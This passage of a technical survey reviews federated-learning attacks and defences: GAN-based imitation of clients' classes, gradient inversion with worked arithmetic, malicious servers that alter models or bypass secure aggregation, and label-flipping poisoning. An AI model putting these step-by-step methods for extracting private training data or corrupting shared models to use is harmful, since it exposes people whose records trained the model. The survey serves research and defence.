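Hitaj and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any single record has little effect on what a participant shares. A number called ε limits that effect, and a smaller ε means more noise. The attack worked with ε at 100 and at 10 for each shared parameter. At 0.01 the attack failed, but the shared model also failed to train. Hitaj and colleagues concede that the larger values may offer little protection, so these runs are weak evidence about noise in general. They make a stronger theoretical argument that hiding any one record doesn't hide what the records in a class have in common. They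 expected that noise calibrated to hide a participant's whole dataset would stop the attack, but they did not know how to build a practical system that used it.

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack either, because the attacker needs only the global model.

### A typical member of a class

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) explains why the pictures look so convincing. A GAN learns what the members of a class have in common. Handwritten 9s all look similar, so a generated 9 resembles every 9, including those in the training set. The same is true when a class consists of photographs of one person. When Melis and colleagues ran a GAN attack on a model that classified faces by gender, the attack produced generic female faces that did not reveal which women were in the training data.

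They found no evidence that Hitaj and colleagues' method could even distinguish a training image from another member of its class. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, nevertheless says GAN attacks can determine whether a specific record was in a client's training set. The MNIST and AT&T experiments did not test this, and they could not easily have shown whether the method copied training images or only imitated them, because images within a class look alike in both collections.

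Hitaj and colleagues also ran a GAN on the roughly 6,000 varied photographs in CIFAR-10's horse class. They claim only that an attacker could infer from the output that a class with a meaningless name contained animals, probably horses.

Whether a likeness violates privacy depends on what the class is. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) defines leakage as what an attacker can learn about the training data from a model but not from other models trained on different data from the same distribution. By this definition, a generic 9 is not leakage. Neither is a likeness of Alice's face, since an attacker could also get it from a model trained on other photographs of her, yet Alice might reasonably object to a stranger having it. The definition is better suited to membership inference, which concerns particular records. In the paper's experiments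 with four participants and CIFAR-100, a client that only observed the shared model could tell training images from others with 72% to 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How realistic the assumptions are

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* criticizes the attack for assuming that one client holds all the data of a class, that the attacker knows this, and that the members of the class look alike. It reports that Nasr and colleagues had already found these assumptions unrealistic. Melis and colleagues knew of no deployment in which one client held all of a class's data.

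The attack assumes that one client holds all the data for a class, mainly so that the attacker can link the generated images to that client. If ten hospitals hold X-rays of the same disease, a generated X-ray shows what the disease looks like but nothing specific to one hospital. A face-recognition system in which each user supplies only their own photographs would meet the assumption, and the 41-participant test resembles such a system.

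The review also says that the attacker must take part in more than 50 consecutive rounds. Hitaj and colleagues don't state this as a requirement. They report clear images "after only 50 epochs per participant", where an epoch is one pass through the data, and good results once the shared model reaches 80% accuracy. Still, their attacker took part throughout training, and the method needs repeated access. In the earlier example of a million phones, each phone takes part about once in a thousand rounds, so it would need about 50,000 rounds to take part 50 times, which is five times the upper end of the typical range for the number of training rounds given in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. A hospital that takes part in every round would need only 50 rounds.

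The review also objects that Hitaj and colleagues trained on batches of one image in the AT&T tests, which is slow and unstable in practice. They did this only in the test with 41 participants, and used batches of 32 in the other AT&T experiments. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) adds that training a GAN takes a lot of computing power, which makes the attack less suitable for consumer devices.

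Averaging may be a bigger obstacle. Hitaj and colleagues expected their attack to work equally well in Google's federated learning, but their participants trained in turn, so the attacker's changes went into the model without being averaged with anyone else's. With FedAvg and 20 equal clients, the attacker's update has a weight of one twentieth. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018) tested the attack on AT&T faces with 20 clients and averaging, and it produced no usable images. The paper also argues that an ordinary client cannot add an extra class to the shared model.

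*Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) redesigns the attack for clients that train in parallel and reports that a client could still generate samples of a class missing from its own data. Averaging therefore doesn't rule out this kind of attack, even if it defeated the original version in Wang and colleagues' test.

### Aiming at one client from the server

Wang and colleagues' own attack runs on the server, which can examine each client's update separately. The attacker can therefore look for what distinguishes one client's data from the other clients' data, even when several clients hold the same classes.

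The server's discriminator has the same structure as the shared model except for its final layer, which predicts whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it comes from the victim. In each round, the server resets the discriminator to the global model plus the victim's update. For real images, it uses a test set like one a server would keep to check the model's accuracy. To approximate each client's data, it uses gradient inversion, which searches for images that would produce the update the client sent. The server trains the discriminator on these rough images to recognise the victim's data, and the generator then learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as the victim's.

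This version is passive. In an active version, the server isolates the victim from the other clients' updates, as the hostile server does in Nasr and colleagues' attack. Isolating the victim produces better images but slightly lowers the shared model's accuracy.

To test whether the attack could pick out one client, Wang and colleagues made the victim's data visibly different from the other clients' data. In the MNIST test, each of ten clients had 100 images drawn from three digits, and the victim's digits were more rotated than the others'. The attack generated digits with the same rotation as the victim's. In the AT&T test, also with ten clients, the victim had photographs of two people wearing glasses, while other clients had photographs of the same people without them. The attack produced clear faces of those two people with glasses, and distorted faces for everyone else.

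These results include something specific to the victim as well as a likeness of the class. Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the attack reconstructs actual training samples, but they judged the match by eye. Their only numerical measure of the images was the inception score, which is higher for images that are recognisable and varied. On AT&T with 20 clients, the passive attack scored 1.42, the active attack 1.61 and Hitaj and colleagues' attack 1.18. Real photographs scored 1.55, less than the active attack's output, so the score doesn't measure how faithful an image is to the original.

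The server's attack also depends on seeing the victim's update, which secure aggregation would hide.

### Defences against the attack

One defense is to hide the classes from the attacker. *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019) replaces each class label with a long random key and gives participants only their own keys. In its experiments, the attacker could no longer choose a class to imitate, and its generator could not reconstruct any class. *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) instead aims to stop the attacker's GAN from learning the distinctive visual features of a victim's images. This approach is meant to avoid the burden that encryption puts on small devices and the loss of accuracy that noise causes.

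Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*, treat the attack as inferring a distribution, which describes its result more accurately than "reconstruction". Their defence, InferGuard, is a form of robust aggregation. The server takes the median of the clients' updates separately for each parameter, then discards any update $g_i$ that is too far from the median update $g_{\text{med}}$. It averages the updates that satisfy

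$$\lVert g_i - g_{\text{med}} \rVert_2 \le \lambda \lVert g_{\text{med}} \rVert_2$$

With λ = 2, for example, an update can differ from the median by up to twice the median update's length.

Xu and colleagues used ten clients, one of them malicious, and gave each class to five clients. On MNIST, the attacker began trying to imitate 3s in round 50 of 300. The main measure was structural similarity, where 1 means identical images and a lower score means better protection. The table compares InferGuard with plain averaging and with the best of nine other defences on each dataset.

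| Images | Plain averaging | Best other defence | InferGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AT&T faces | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

InferGuard did best on every dataset except SVHN, where compressing the updates worked better. Differential privacy made little difference, and on MNIST it scored 0.57, slightly worse than no defence.

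The protection nearly disappeared when Xu and colleagues had the attacker adapt by keeping every parameter of its local model close to the global model, so that its update would look ordinary. On MNIST, similarity was then 0.48 with InferGuard and 0.50 with plain averaging. A difference of 0.02 hardly supports their claim that the defence is effective even against strong adaptive attacks. They set λ separately for each dataset, at values from 1.2 to 3.0, but a server that had never seen the attack would have to guess a suitable value. InferGuard also has to inspect individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

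*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) distinguishes GAN attacks, which generate inputs resembling other clients' data, from attacks that use the gradients clients upload. It takes the gradient approach, which can recover individual training examples more precisely.

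## Recovering training images from shared gradients

Gradient inversion reconstructs a client's actual training images from its update, not just images typical of a class. The attacker is usually the server. In some networks, recovering an image takes a single division. In most others, the attacker has to search for an image that would produce a matching gradient, and success depends heavily on the size of the images, how many are in the batch and how long the client trains before sending its update.

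### Why a gradient can contain its input

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and then adds a number called the bias, $b$. Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss $\ell$ rises as the neuron's total rises. Raising the bias slightly raises the total by the same amount, so the bias gradient is $c$. Raising $w_i$ slightly raises the total by $x_i$ times as much, so the weight gradient is $c\,x_i$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input:

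$$\frac{\partial \ell / \partial w_i}{\partial \ell / \partial b} = \frac{c\,x_i}{c} = x_i$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the server receives a bias gradient of 0.5 and a weight gradient of (0.1, 0.4). Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the image, (0.2, 0.8).

When a batch contains two images, their gradients add up. Averaging them instead halves both the weight and bias gradients, so the division gives the same result. If the second image is (0.6, 0.4) and contributes 0.3 to the bias gradient, it contributes (0.18, 0.12) to the weight gradient. The server receives totals of 0.8 and (0.28, 0.52), and the division gives (0.35, 0.65), a 5:3 blend of the first and second images. The contributions can also have opposite signs. If the second image contributes −0.3 to the bias gradient, the division gives (−0.4, 1.4), which isn't a valid image if pixel values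 run from 0 to 1.

Larger batches can still leak individual images because many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces a neuron's negative totals with zero. An image that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers the image exactly.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, point out that the result is the original image only when the fully connected layer is the network's first layer. Most image networks start with convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the picture. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind became much less effective with convolutional layers, large inputs and several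 training examples, and proposes extensions for these cases.

### Searching for an image that fits

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced the division with a search that works on convolutional networks too. The attacker makes a dummy image of random noise and a random dummy label, and computes the gradient they would produce in the shared model. The attacker then adjusts both to bring this gradient closer to the client's, and repeats. Ordinary training changes the parameters to suit the images, while this search keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image:

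$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla W(x', y') - \nabla W \rVert^2$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the dummy image and label, $\nabla W(x', y')$ is their gradient, and $\nabla W$ is the gradient the client sent.

The attacker works out how to adjust the image by differentiating a gradient, so the network must be smooth enough to differentiate twice. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU in their ResNet-56 with the smooth sigmoid function and removed the strides, which make a layer skip positions in the image. They state that the attack can happen at any time during training, but they tested it in these experiments only with random, untrained parameters.

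The attack recovered images from MNIST, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and LFW (face photographs) that were almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four datasets, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier GAN attack. The GAN attack worked well only on MNIST. On SVHN it produced a recognisable 9 that was not the training image, and on CIFAR-100 it failed completely. The newer attack also recovered most of the wording of three sentences from the gradients of BERT, a language model, within 30 iterations.

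*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* reports that the attack from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* needs just 50 iterations for MNIST and around 500 for CIFAR and LFW, and uses this as evidence that simple datasets make attacks look more effective than they are. The text of *Deep Leakage from Gradients* says that MNIST images are the easiest to recover and that complex images such as faces take more iterations, but it doesn't give those counts. The review presumably took them from a figure that shows the reconstruction in progress on one image from each dataset. They are therefore rough readings from single examples, and they don't establish a tenfold difference between MNIST and CIFAR.

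The search is harder for batches of images, partly because the order of the images doesn't affect the gradient. Eight images have 40,320 possible orders, all equally good solutions, and the search can switch back and forth between them. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting one image at a time, but their attack still worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions up to 64 by 64 pixels.

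### Finding the label first

Later attackers made the search easier by working out the label beforehand. Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, and *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes it as reading the label from the signs of the last layer's gradient. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for each class's output is the probability the model gave that class, minus one if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative value. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is correct, the values are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7.

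Averaging over several images can hide a label. Suppose a second image belongs to the second class, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its values are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, and the averages for the two images are 0.15, 0.15 and −0.3. The second class now has the same positive value as the first class, which neither image belongs to. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* therefore says that Zhao and colleagues' method works only at a batch size of one. Later methods estimate how many images of each class a batch contains, and most recent tests assume that the attacker knows the labels.

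### Helping the search with prior knowledge

Geiping and colleagues changed the search in two ways in 2020. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, using cosine distance, and they added a penalty for images that aren't smooth:

$$\min_{x} \; 1 - \frac{\langle g(x), g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g^* \rVert} + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here $g^*$ is the client's gradient and $g(x)$ is the gradient for a candidate image $x$. Gradients of (0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero, even though one is twice as long. *Images in Motion?* (2025) explains that using cosine distance made the attack less sensitive to changes in gradient size. TV is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 has a total variation of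 0.1, while 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 has 1.7. Photographs usually have less total variation than random noise, so the penalty favours images that look like photographs.

Because the smoothness penalty removes noise from any picture, a cleaner image does not prove that the gradient supplied the missing detail. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) started some searches from a noisy copy of the true image. The results were cleaner than the starting points even for models that resisted the attack. The team attributes much of this improvement to the penalty.

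A generator trained on public images gives the attacker stronger prior knowledge. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes how the attacker searches over the generator's input, called the latent vector, instead of over the pixels. This makes the search much smaller, since a latent vector may have only a few hundred numbers, compared with 150,528 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Every candidate also looks realistic.

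However, a realistic image from a generator may be wrong. According to Guo and colleagues, a fixed generator can produce only images that resemble the original in meaning, and its training data must be similar to the client's. Adjusting the generator's parameters recovers pixels more accurately, but in their tests this worked only when the shared model used the sigmoid function. *GUIDE* (2025) adds that searching a generator's latent space often requires extra fine-tuning for each image, which increases the computation required.

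### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can change the shared model to make individual images easier to separate. Fowl and colleagues proposed inserting a fully connected layer at the front of the network, with neurons that respond to brightness. One neuron might respond to every image brighter than 0.4 and the next to every image brighter than 0.5. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the contribution of images with brightness between 0.4 and 0.5. If there is just one such image, dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient recovers it exactly. With enough of these neurons, batch size has little effect on the attack.

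Other attacks keep the network's structure and change only its parameters. Boenisch and colleagues set the first layer's weights so that each neuron rarely responds, which makes a neuron more likely to respond to only one image. Wen and colleagues lower the model's confidence in a chosen class, so that images of that class dominate the gradient. Pasquini and colleagues get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients, so that the sum of the updates reveals the target client's contribution.

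Guo and colleagues consider these attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes. Detection requires someone to inspect the model. A hospital could inspect each one it receives, but a phone's owner would have to rely on the app, which usually comes from the company that runs the server. The objection is therefore stronger for cross-silo federations than for cross-device ones.

### Six levels of assumption

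In *SoK*, a systematisation of knowledge about gradient inversion attacks, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that these attacks pose a limited threat in practice because their success depends on assumptions that favour the attacker. They rank these assumptions by how easily a real attacker could satisfy them.

| Level | What the attacker has | Du and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, the size of the images and how many there are | Readily available |
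| 1 | General knowledge, such as the smoothness of photographs | Readily available |
| 2 | Knowledge of the client's data distribution, which helps to train a generator | Strong assumption |
| 3 | The client's training settings, such as learning rate and batch size | Strong assumption |
| 4 | Averages and variances from the client's normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network | Strong assumption |
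| 5 | The ability to tamper with the model or the protocol | Unrealistic |

Zhu and colleagues' attack needs only level 0. But level 3 seems too high on the scale. Du and colleagues say the server typically doesn't know a client's training settings, but *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* describes the standard procedure as one where the server sends out the training algorithm along with the model. The server would then know most of the settings because it chose them.

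Knowing the clients' training settings made little difference to the attacker's results. In these tests, clients split their data into small batches and took one step on each. After ten steps on CIFAR-10, the distance between recovered and original images was 0.143 when the attacker knew the settings and 0.145 when it didn't.

### The effect of local training

Those distances are LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) scores. Both pictures are run through a neural network trained on images, and the score measures how much the network's internal responses to them differ, with zero meaning no difference.

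Du and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how well an attacker can recover images when a client takes several training steps before sending an update, as in FedAvg. The attacker treats the update as a single gradient. The clients had four images from CIFAR-10 or eight from CIFAR-100, and used all of them in every step.

| Dataset | Search over | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
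| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent vectors | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent vectors | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.151 | 0.185 |

The distance rises with every increase in the number of steps. For the pixel search on CIFAR-10, it is 13 times as large after eight steps as after one, and the earlier FedAvg example used 300 steps. The table supports the earlier caution about applying FedSGD results to FedAvg, but it covers only two attacks. Neither is the one Dimitrov and colleagues designed in 2022 for updates that accumulate over several passes through the data.

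Du and colleagues go further and treat any LPIPS score above 0.1 as a failed attack because, they say, the image is then "completely unrecognizable". Their support for this cut-off is weak. They check it by counting the images that leak private information, but an image counts only if its own LPIPS score is below 0.1 and it passes a test of pixel accuracy. The count is therefore bound to fall as average scores approach 0.1, whether or not people can still recognize the images. A proper check would have people match recovered images to the originals.

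They also apply the cut-off inconsistently. They say the attacker can still reconstruct the data after two steps, although the pixel search on CIFAR-10 scores 0.123 at that point. Averages can also hide leaks. In a test with batches of 100 images, the latent search had an average score of 0.132, yet repeated attempts recovered the most vulnerable image 8.75% of the time by their own definition of recovery. The distances rise regardless of the cut-off, but the claim about exactly where the attack stops working depends on it.

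Du and colleagues also point out that an attack can score well without recovering the details that matter. In their examples from ImageNet, a collection of large and varied photographs, the attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed. A latent search did poorly on images unlike its generator's training data, such as cartoon guitars.

### When different images share a gradient

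Du and colleagues offer a theorem about when exact recovery is impossible. Let $\Phi$ be the function that turns a batch of images into a gradient, $p$ the number of parameters, $B$ the number of images and $D$ the number of values in each image. The theorem states that if $p < B \times D$, there is some change $\Delta$ to the batch $x$ that leaves the gradient the same:

$$\Phi(x) = \Phi(x + \Delta)$$

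The idea is that the gradient supplies $p$ equations, which is too few to determine $B \times D$ unknowns. The proof is only approximate because it replaces $\Phi$ with a linear approximation near $x$. A linear system with more unknowns than equations has many solutions, but a change that doesn't affect the approximation may still slightly affect the real gradient. For example, the function $a^2 + b^2$ maps two numbers to one and has zero slope in every direction at (0, 0), yet no other pair of real numbers gives 0. The theorem is plausible as a general tendency but not proved for every batch.

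The theorem also does little to explain why attacks failed in the experiments. ResNet-18, which many of these tests use, has about 11 million parameters, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the theorem's condition would require a batch of more than 3,500 images. Du and colleagues found that attacks did well only with batches of fewer than about 30 images and resolutions below 64 by 64 pixels, and they acknowledge that the practical limit is much lower than the theoretical one. The theorem also doesn't show that $\Delta$ is visible. Two batches with the same gradient might look identical, or one might be noise that an attacker could rule out.

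Guo and colleagues derive a different limit, an error bound that grows with the square root of the number of values in the batch. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels would multiply that part of the bound by seven. But they assume that the quantity the attacker minimises is strongly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and no other dips where a search could get stuck. They blame such dips for the poor results on complex networks, so the bound is more useful for intuition than for prediction.

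In experiments that applied Geiping and colleagues' method to 64 images from each of four datasets, larger batches, larger images and more complex networks all made recovery worse. The attack did worse on a single image with ResNet-50 than on a batch of 64 with ResNet-18. It was also harder when a batch contained several images of the same class, because their gradients are similar.

Training the model also makes it more resistant to these attacks. When Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the attacks worked only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, recovery failed after about 15 rounds. Results from attacks on untrained networks, such as those reported by Zhu and colleagues, therefore show the risk at its highest.

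### Defences that alter the gradient

Clients can make inversion harder by changing the gradient before they send it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a model that was 76.3% accurate without a defence. Adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 reduced accuracy to 73.3% but didn't stop the attack. A variance of 0.01 stopped it but reduced accuracy to 45.3%. Storing each number with half the usual precision barely reduced accuracy but gave no protection. The most promising defence was pruning, which sets the smallest values in the gradient to zero. Recovered images became unrecognisable once clients pruned more than about 20% of the values, and earlier work had shown that clients could drop over 99% without losing accuracy if they compensated for the resulting error.

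Later attacks weakened that conclusion. *Images in Motion?* cites an improved attack that could recover data even from heavily compressed or pruned gradients. Du and colleagues tested Yue and colleagues' similar attack in a federation of 100 clients that used FedAvg. The victim had ten images. The scores below are LPIPS, which measures how different the recovered images look from the originals, so higher scores mean better protection.

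| Model and dataset | Rounding to few levels | Pruning | Clipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.190 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.186 |

Clipping, which caps extreme values, protected least overall. Adding noise protected most, but Du and colleagues prefer rounding because it reduces accuracy less. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, rounding each value to two bits reduced accuracy by at most 5%. Their conclusion that trivial measures "easily defend" against the strongest attacks is too generous, because they again rely on the 0.1 cut-off and count a loss of up to 30% in accuracy as acceptable.

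### Tests on modern networks

Valadi and colleagues tried to make the attack as strong as possible and then tested it on networks people might deploy. The server was honest-but-curious and had the labels, and each client trained on one image for one step. The team attacked five modern networks that classify ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Only one, Swin-T, leaked anything recognisable, and it leaked only coarse shapes and colours. With a second image in the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T was almost entirely noise. Three systems that locate objects in photographs also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the normal way.

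To use the same networks on CIFAR-10's small pictures, Valadi and colleagues changed the first layers to keep more detail. The attack then recovered training images almost completely from Swin-T and its successor, SwinV2-T, although SwinV2-T had resisted it on ImageNet. The other three networks resisted on both datasets. A successful attack on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that a network would leak large photographs, partly because adapting a network to CIFAR-10 can create the weakness.

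These results rest on only one target image per setting, and Valadi and colleagues chose the ImageNet target because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. They excluded attacks that use generators or other learned priors, though they mention one, GradViT, that reconstructed 224 by 224 pixel images from vision transformers. They warn against applying their conclusions to medical imaging, where small networks and low-resolution images are common.

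The question has already affected a real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the models they exchanged might expose personal data through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. Their data were tables rather than images, so the results on large photographs wouldn't have settled the matter.

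### Exact recovery from larger batches

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi provide the strongest recent evidence that the threat is larger than these re-evaluations suggest. They return to networks whose first layer is fully connected and recover many images from one gradient without altering the model. Their attack first finds neurons that respond to only one image and recovers that image by division. It then works out the image's label, calculates the image's contribution to every other neuron's gradient, and subtracts that contribution.

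In the earlier example of two images, the totals were 0.8 and (0.28, 0.52). If the attacker has already recovered the first image from another neuron, they can subtract that image's contributions of 0.5 and (0.1, 0.4). That leaves 0.3 and (0.18, 0.12), and dividing (0.18, 0.12) by 0.3 gives the second image, (0.6, 0.4). Each recovered image may allow the attacker to recover others in the same way. The attack stops when every remaining neuron mixes at least two unknown images.

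The table gives the share of each batch that a server recovered by observation alone. HARUS contains measurements of human movement from smartphones.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |

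MNIST was the easiest dataset for Zhu and colleagues' search but is the hardest for this attack. Image size can't explain the difficulty, since the attack recovered every image in a batch of 64 from Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format. Testing on MNIST alone would make Zhu and colleagues' search look more effective than it is, and this attack less effective.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi conclude that a passive server can recover 94% to 100% of batches of up to 128, but at 128 it can do so on only two of their eight datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. A malicious server that adjusts the first layer's biases does much better, recovering over 90% of batches of several hundred on many of the datasets.

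The result contradicts Du and colleagues' claim that, without tampering, this kind of direct calculation can recover only a single image. It doesn't contradict Valadi and colleagues' results, which concern searches on much more complex networks. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used a two-layer network with random parameters and a single FedSGD gradient, and they leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work. Few modern image classifiers begin with a fully connected layer, but it is a natural choice for tables of patient records. The attack may therefore matter more to a project like the Swedish one than to a federation that trains on photographs.

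## Making a model confuse one class with another

Unlike gradient inversion, this kind of attack changes the shared model. A malicious client can make the model label dogs as cats, either by flipping labels in its training data or by enlarging a harmful update so that it still has an effect after the server averages the updates. Flipping labels takes no skill, but it does little damage unless the attacker controls many clients or much of a class's data. With an enlarged update, one client out of ten can change the model's answer, but the server can notice the update or limit its size.

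### Measuring damage to one class

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 test pictures into sandals, sneakers and other items, and an attacker wants it to label sandals (the source class) as sneakers (the target class). Each cell in this invented example gives the number of pictures before and after the attack.

| True class | Labelled sandal | Labelled sneaker | Labelled other | Recall |
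|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandal (100) | 95 → 35 | 3 → 63 | 2 → 2 | 95% → 35% |
| Sneaker (100) | 2 → 1 | 95 → 96 | 3 → 3 | 95% → 96% |
| Other (800) | 4 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 790 → 790 | 99% → 99% |

The attack lowers overall accuracy from 98.0% to 92.1%, but it lowers recall on sandals (the share of sandals the model labels correctly) from 95% to 35%. The attack success rate is 63%, though the model already mistook 3% of sandals for sneakers before the attack.

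The more classes there are, the harder it is to detect an attack on one of them from overall accuracy. If a model misclassifies every example of one of 100 equally common classes, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. *GShield* (2025) defines targeted label flipping as an attack whose goal includes not significantly degrading overall performance. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), which tests defences for intrusion detection, reports accuracy separately for the attacked class, for classes that are neither source nor target, and for all classes together.

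### Flipping labels

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) studied attackers who can change only their own training data. Each malicious client relabels all its source-class images as the target class and otherwise trains honestly.

Tolpegin and colleagues simulated a federation of 50 clients with IID data, in which the server picked five clients at random in each of 200 rounds. They chose pairs of classes that the model confused often, sometimes or rarely without an attack. The table gives the loss of recall on the source class, in percentage points, for different shares of malicious clients. The second column gives the number of test images, out of 1,000 in the source class, that the model labeled as the target class without an attack.

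| Relabelling | Mistakes without attack | 4% malicious | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: airplane to bird | 16 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10: automobile to truck | 56 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10: dog to cat | 200 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST: trouser to dress | 18 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST: coat to shirt | 51 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 |
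| Fashion-MNIST: shirt to T-shirt | 118 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 |

The attack had a larger effect on airplanes than on dogs at several attack sizes, even though the model already confused dogs with another class more often. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 is more vulnerable than Fashion-MNIST, but this depends on the size of the attack and the pair of classes. It holds for most pairs when 30% of clients are malicious. At 4% and 10%, however, the largest loss in the table is for coats, a Fashion-MNIST class.

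With 40% malicious clients, recall on dogs fell by 69 points to about zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Since dogs are one of ten classes, that drop alone should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, so recall on other classes must have risen. It probably rose on cats, because a model that labels ambiguous animals as cats gets more of the real cats right. In a test that apparently used 10% malicious clients, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs and rose by 3.0 for cats, while the other eight classes together changed by only 0.17.

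These experiments measure lost recall, which is not quite the same as attack success. If the attacker wants dogs labelled as cats, labelling a dog as a horse lowers recall as much as labelling it as a cat, but doesn't achieve the attacker's goal.

### Attacking early or late

Poisoning that stops early does little lasting harm. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, recall on the source class dropped but recovered soon after they left, and the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack.

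Late poisoning matters more, but its effect fades within a few rounds, so the result depends on which clients the server picks at the end. Recall on coats was 51.5% when at least one malicious client took part in the final round and 89.6% when none did. Averaged over three pairs of classes, the difference in recall was 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST.

Tolpegin and colleagues give the loss for coats as 16.0 points in one place and 10.0 in another, apparently for the same setting. The difference may come from how many runs had a malicious client in the last round. When five of 50 clients are malicious and five are chosen per round, the chance that the last round includes at least one malicious client is 42%. Each figure averages ten runs, so one run that ends with a malicious client could move the average by almost four points.

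An attacker can improve these odds by making its clients available more often than honest ones. For example, a compromised phone that is always plugged in could be available when few others are charging. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving malicious clients a 60% to 90% chance of filling each place in a round. In some tests with at least 10% malicious clients, recall fell by more than 20 points. This selection rate is a strong assumption, because it means that attackers who make up a tenth of the federation supply most of the updates in a typical round.

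### How much of the class the attacker holds

With IID data, a tenth of the clients hold about a tenth of every class, but with non-IID data the number of malicious clients may not show how much of a class they hold. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained ten clients with non-IID data to recognise sketches, and the malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts. The malicious clients were chosen again for each test, so five in one test could hold fewer circles than three in another.

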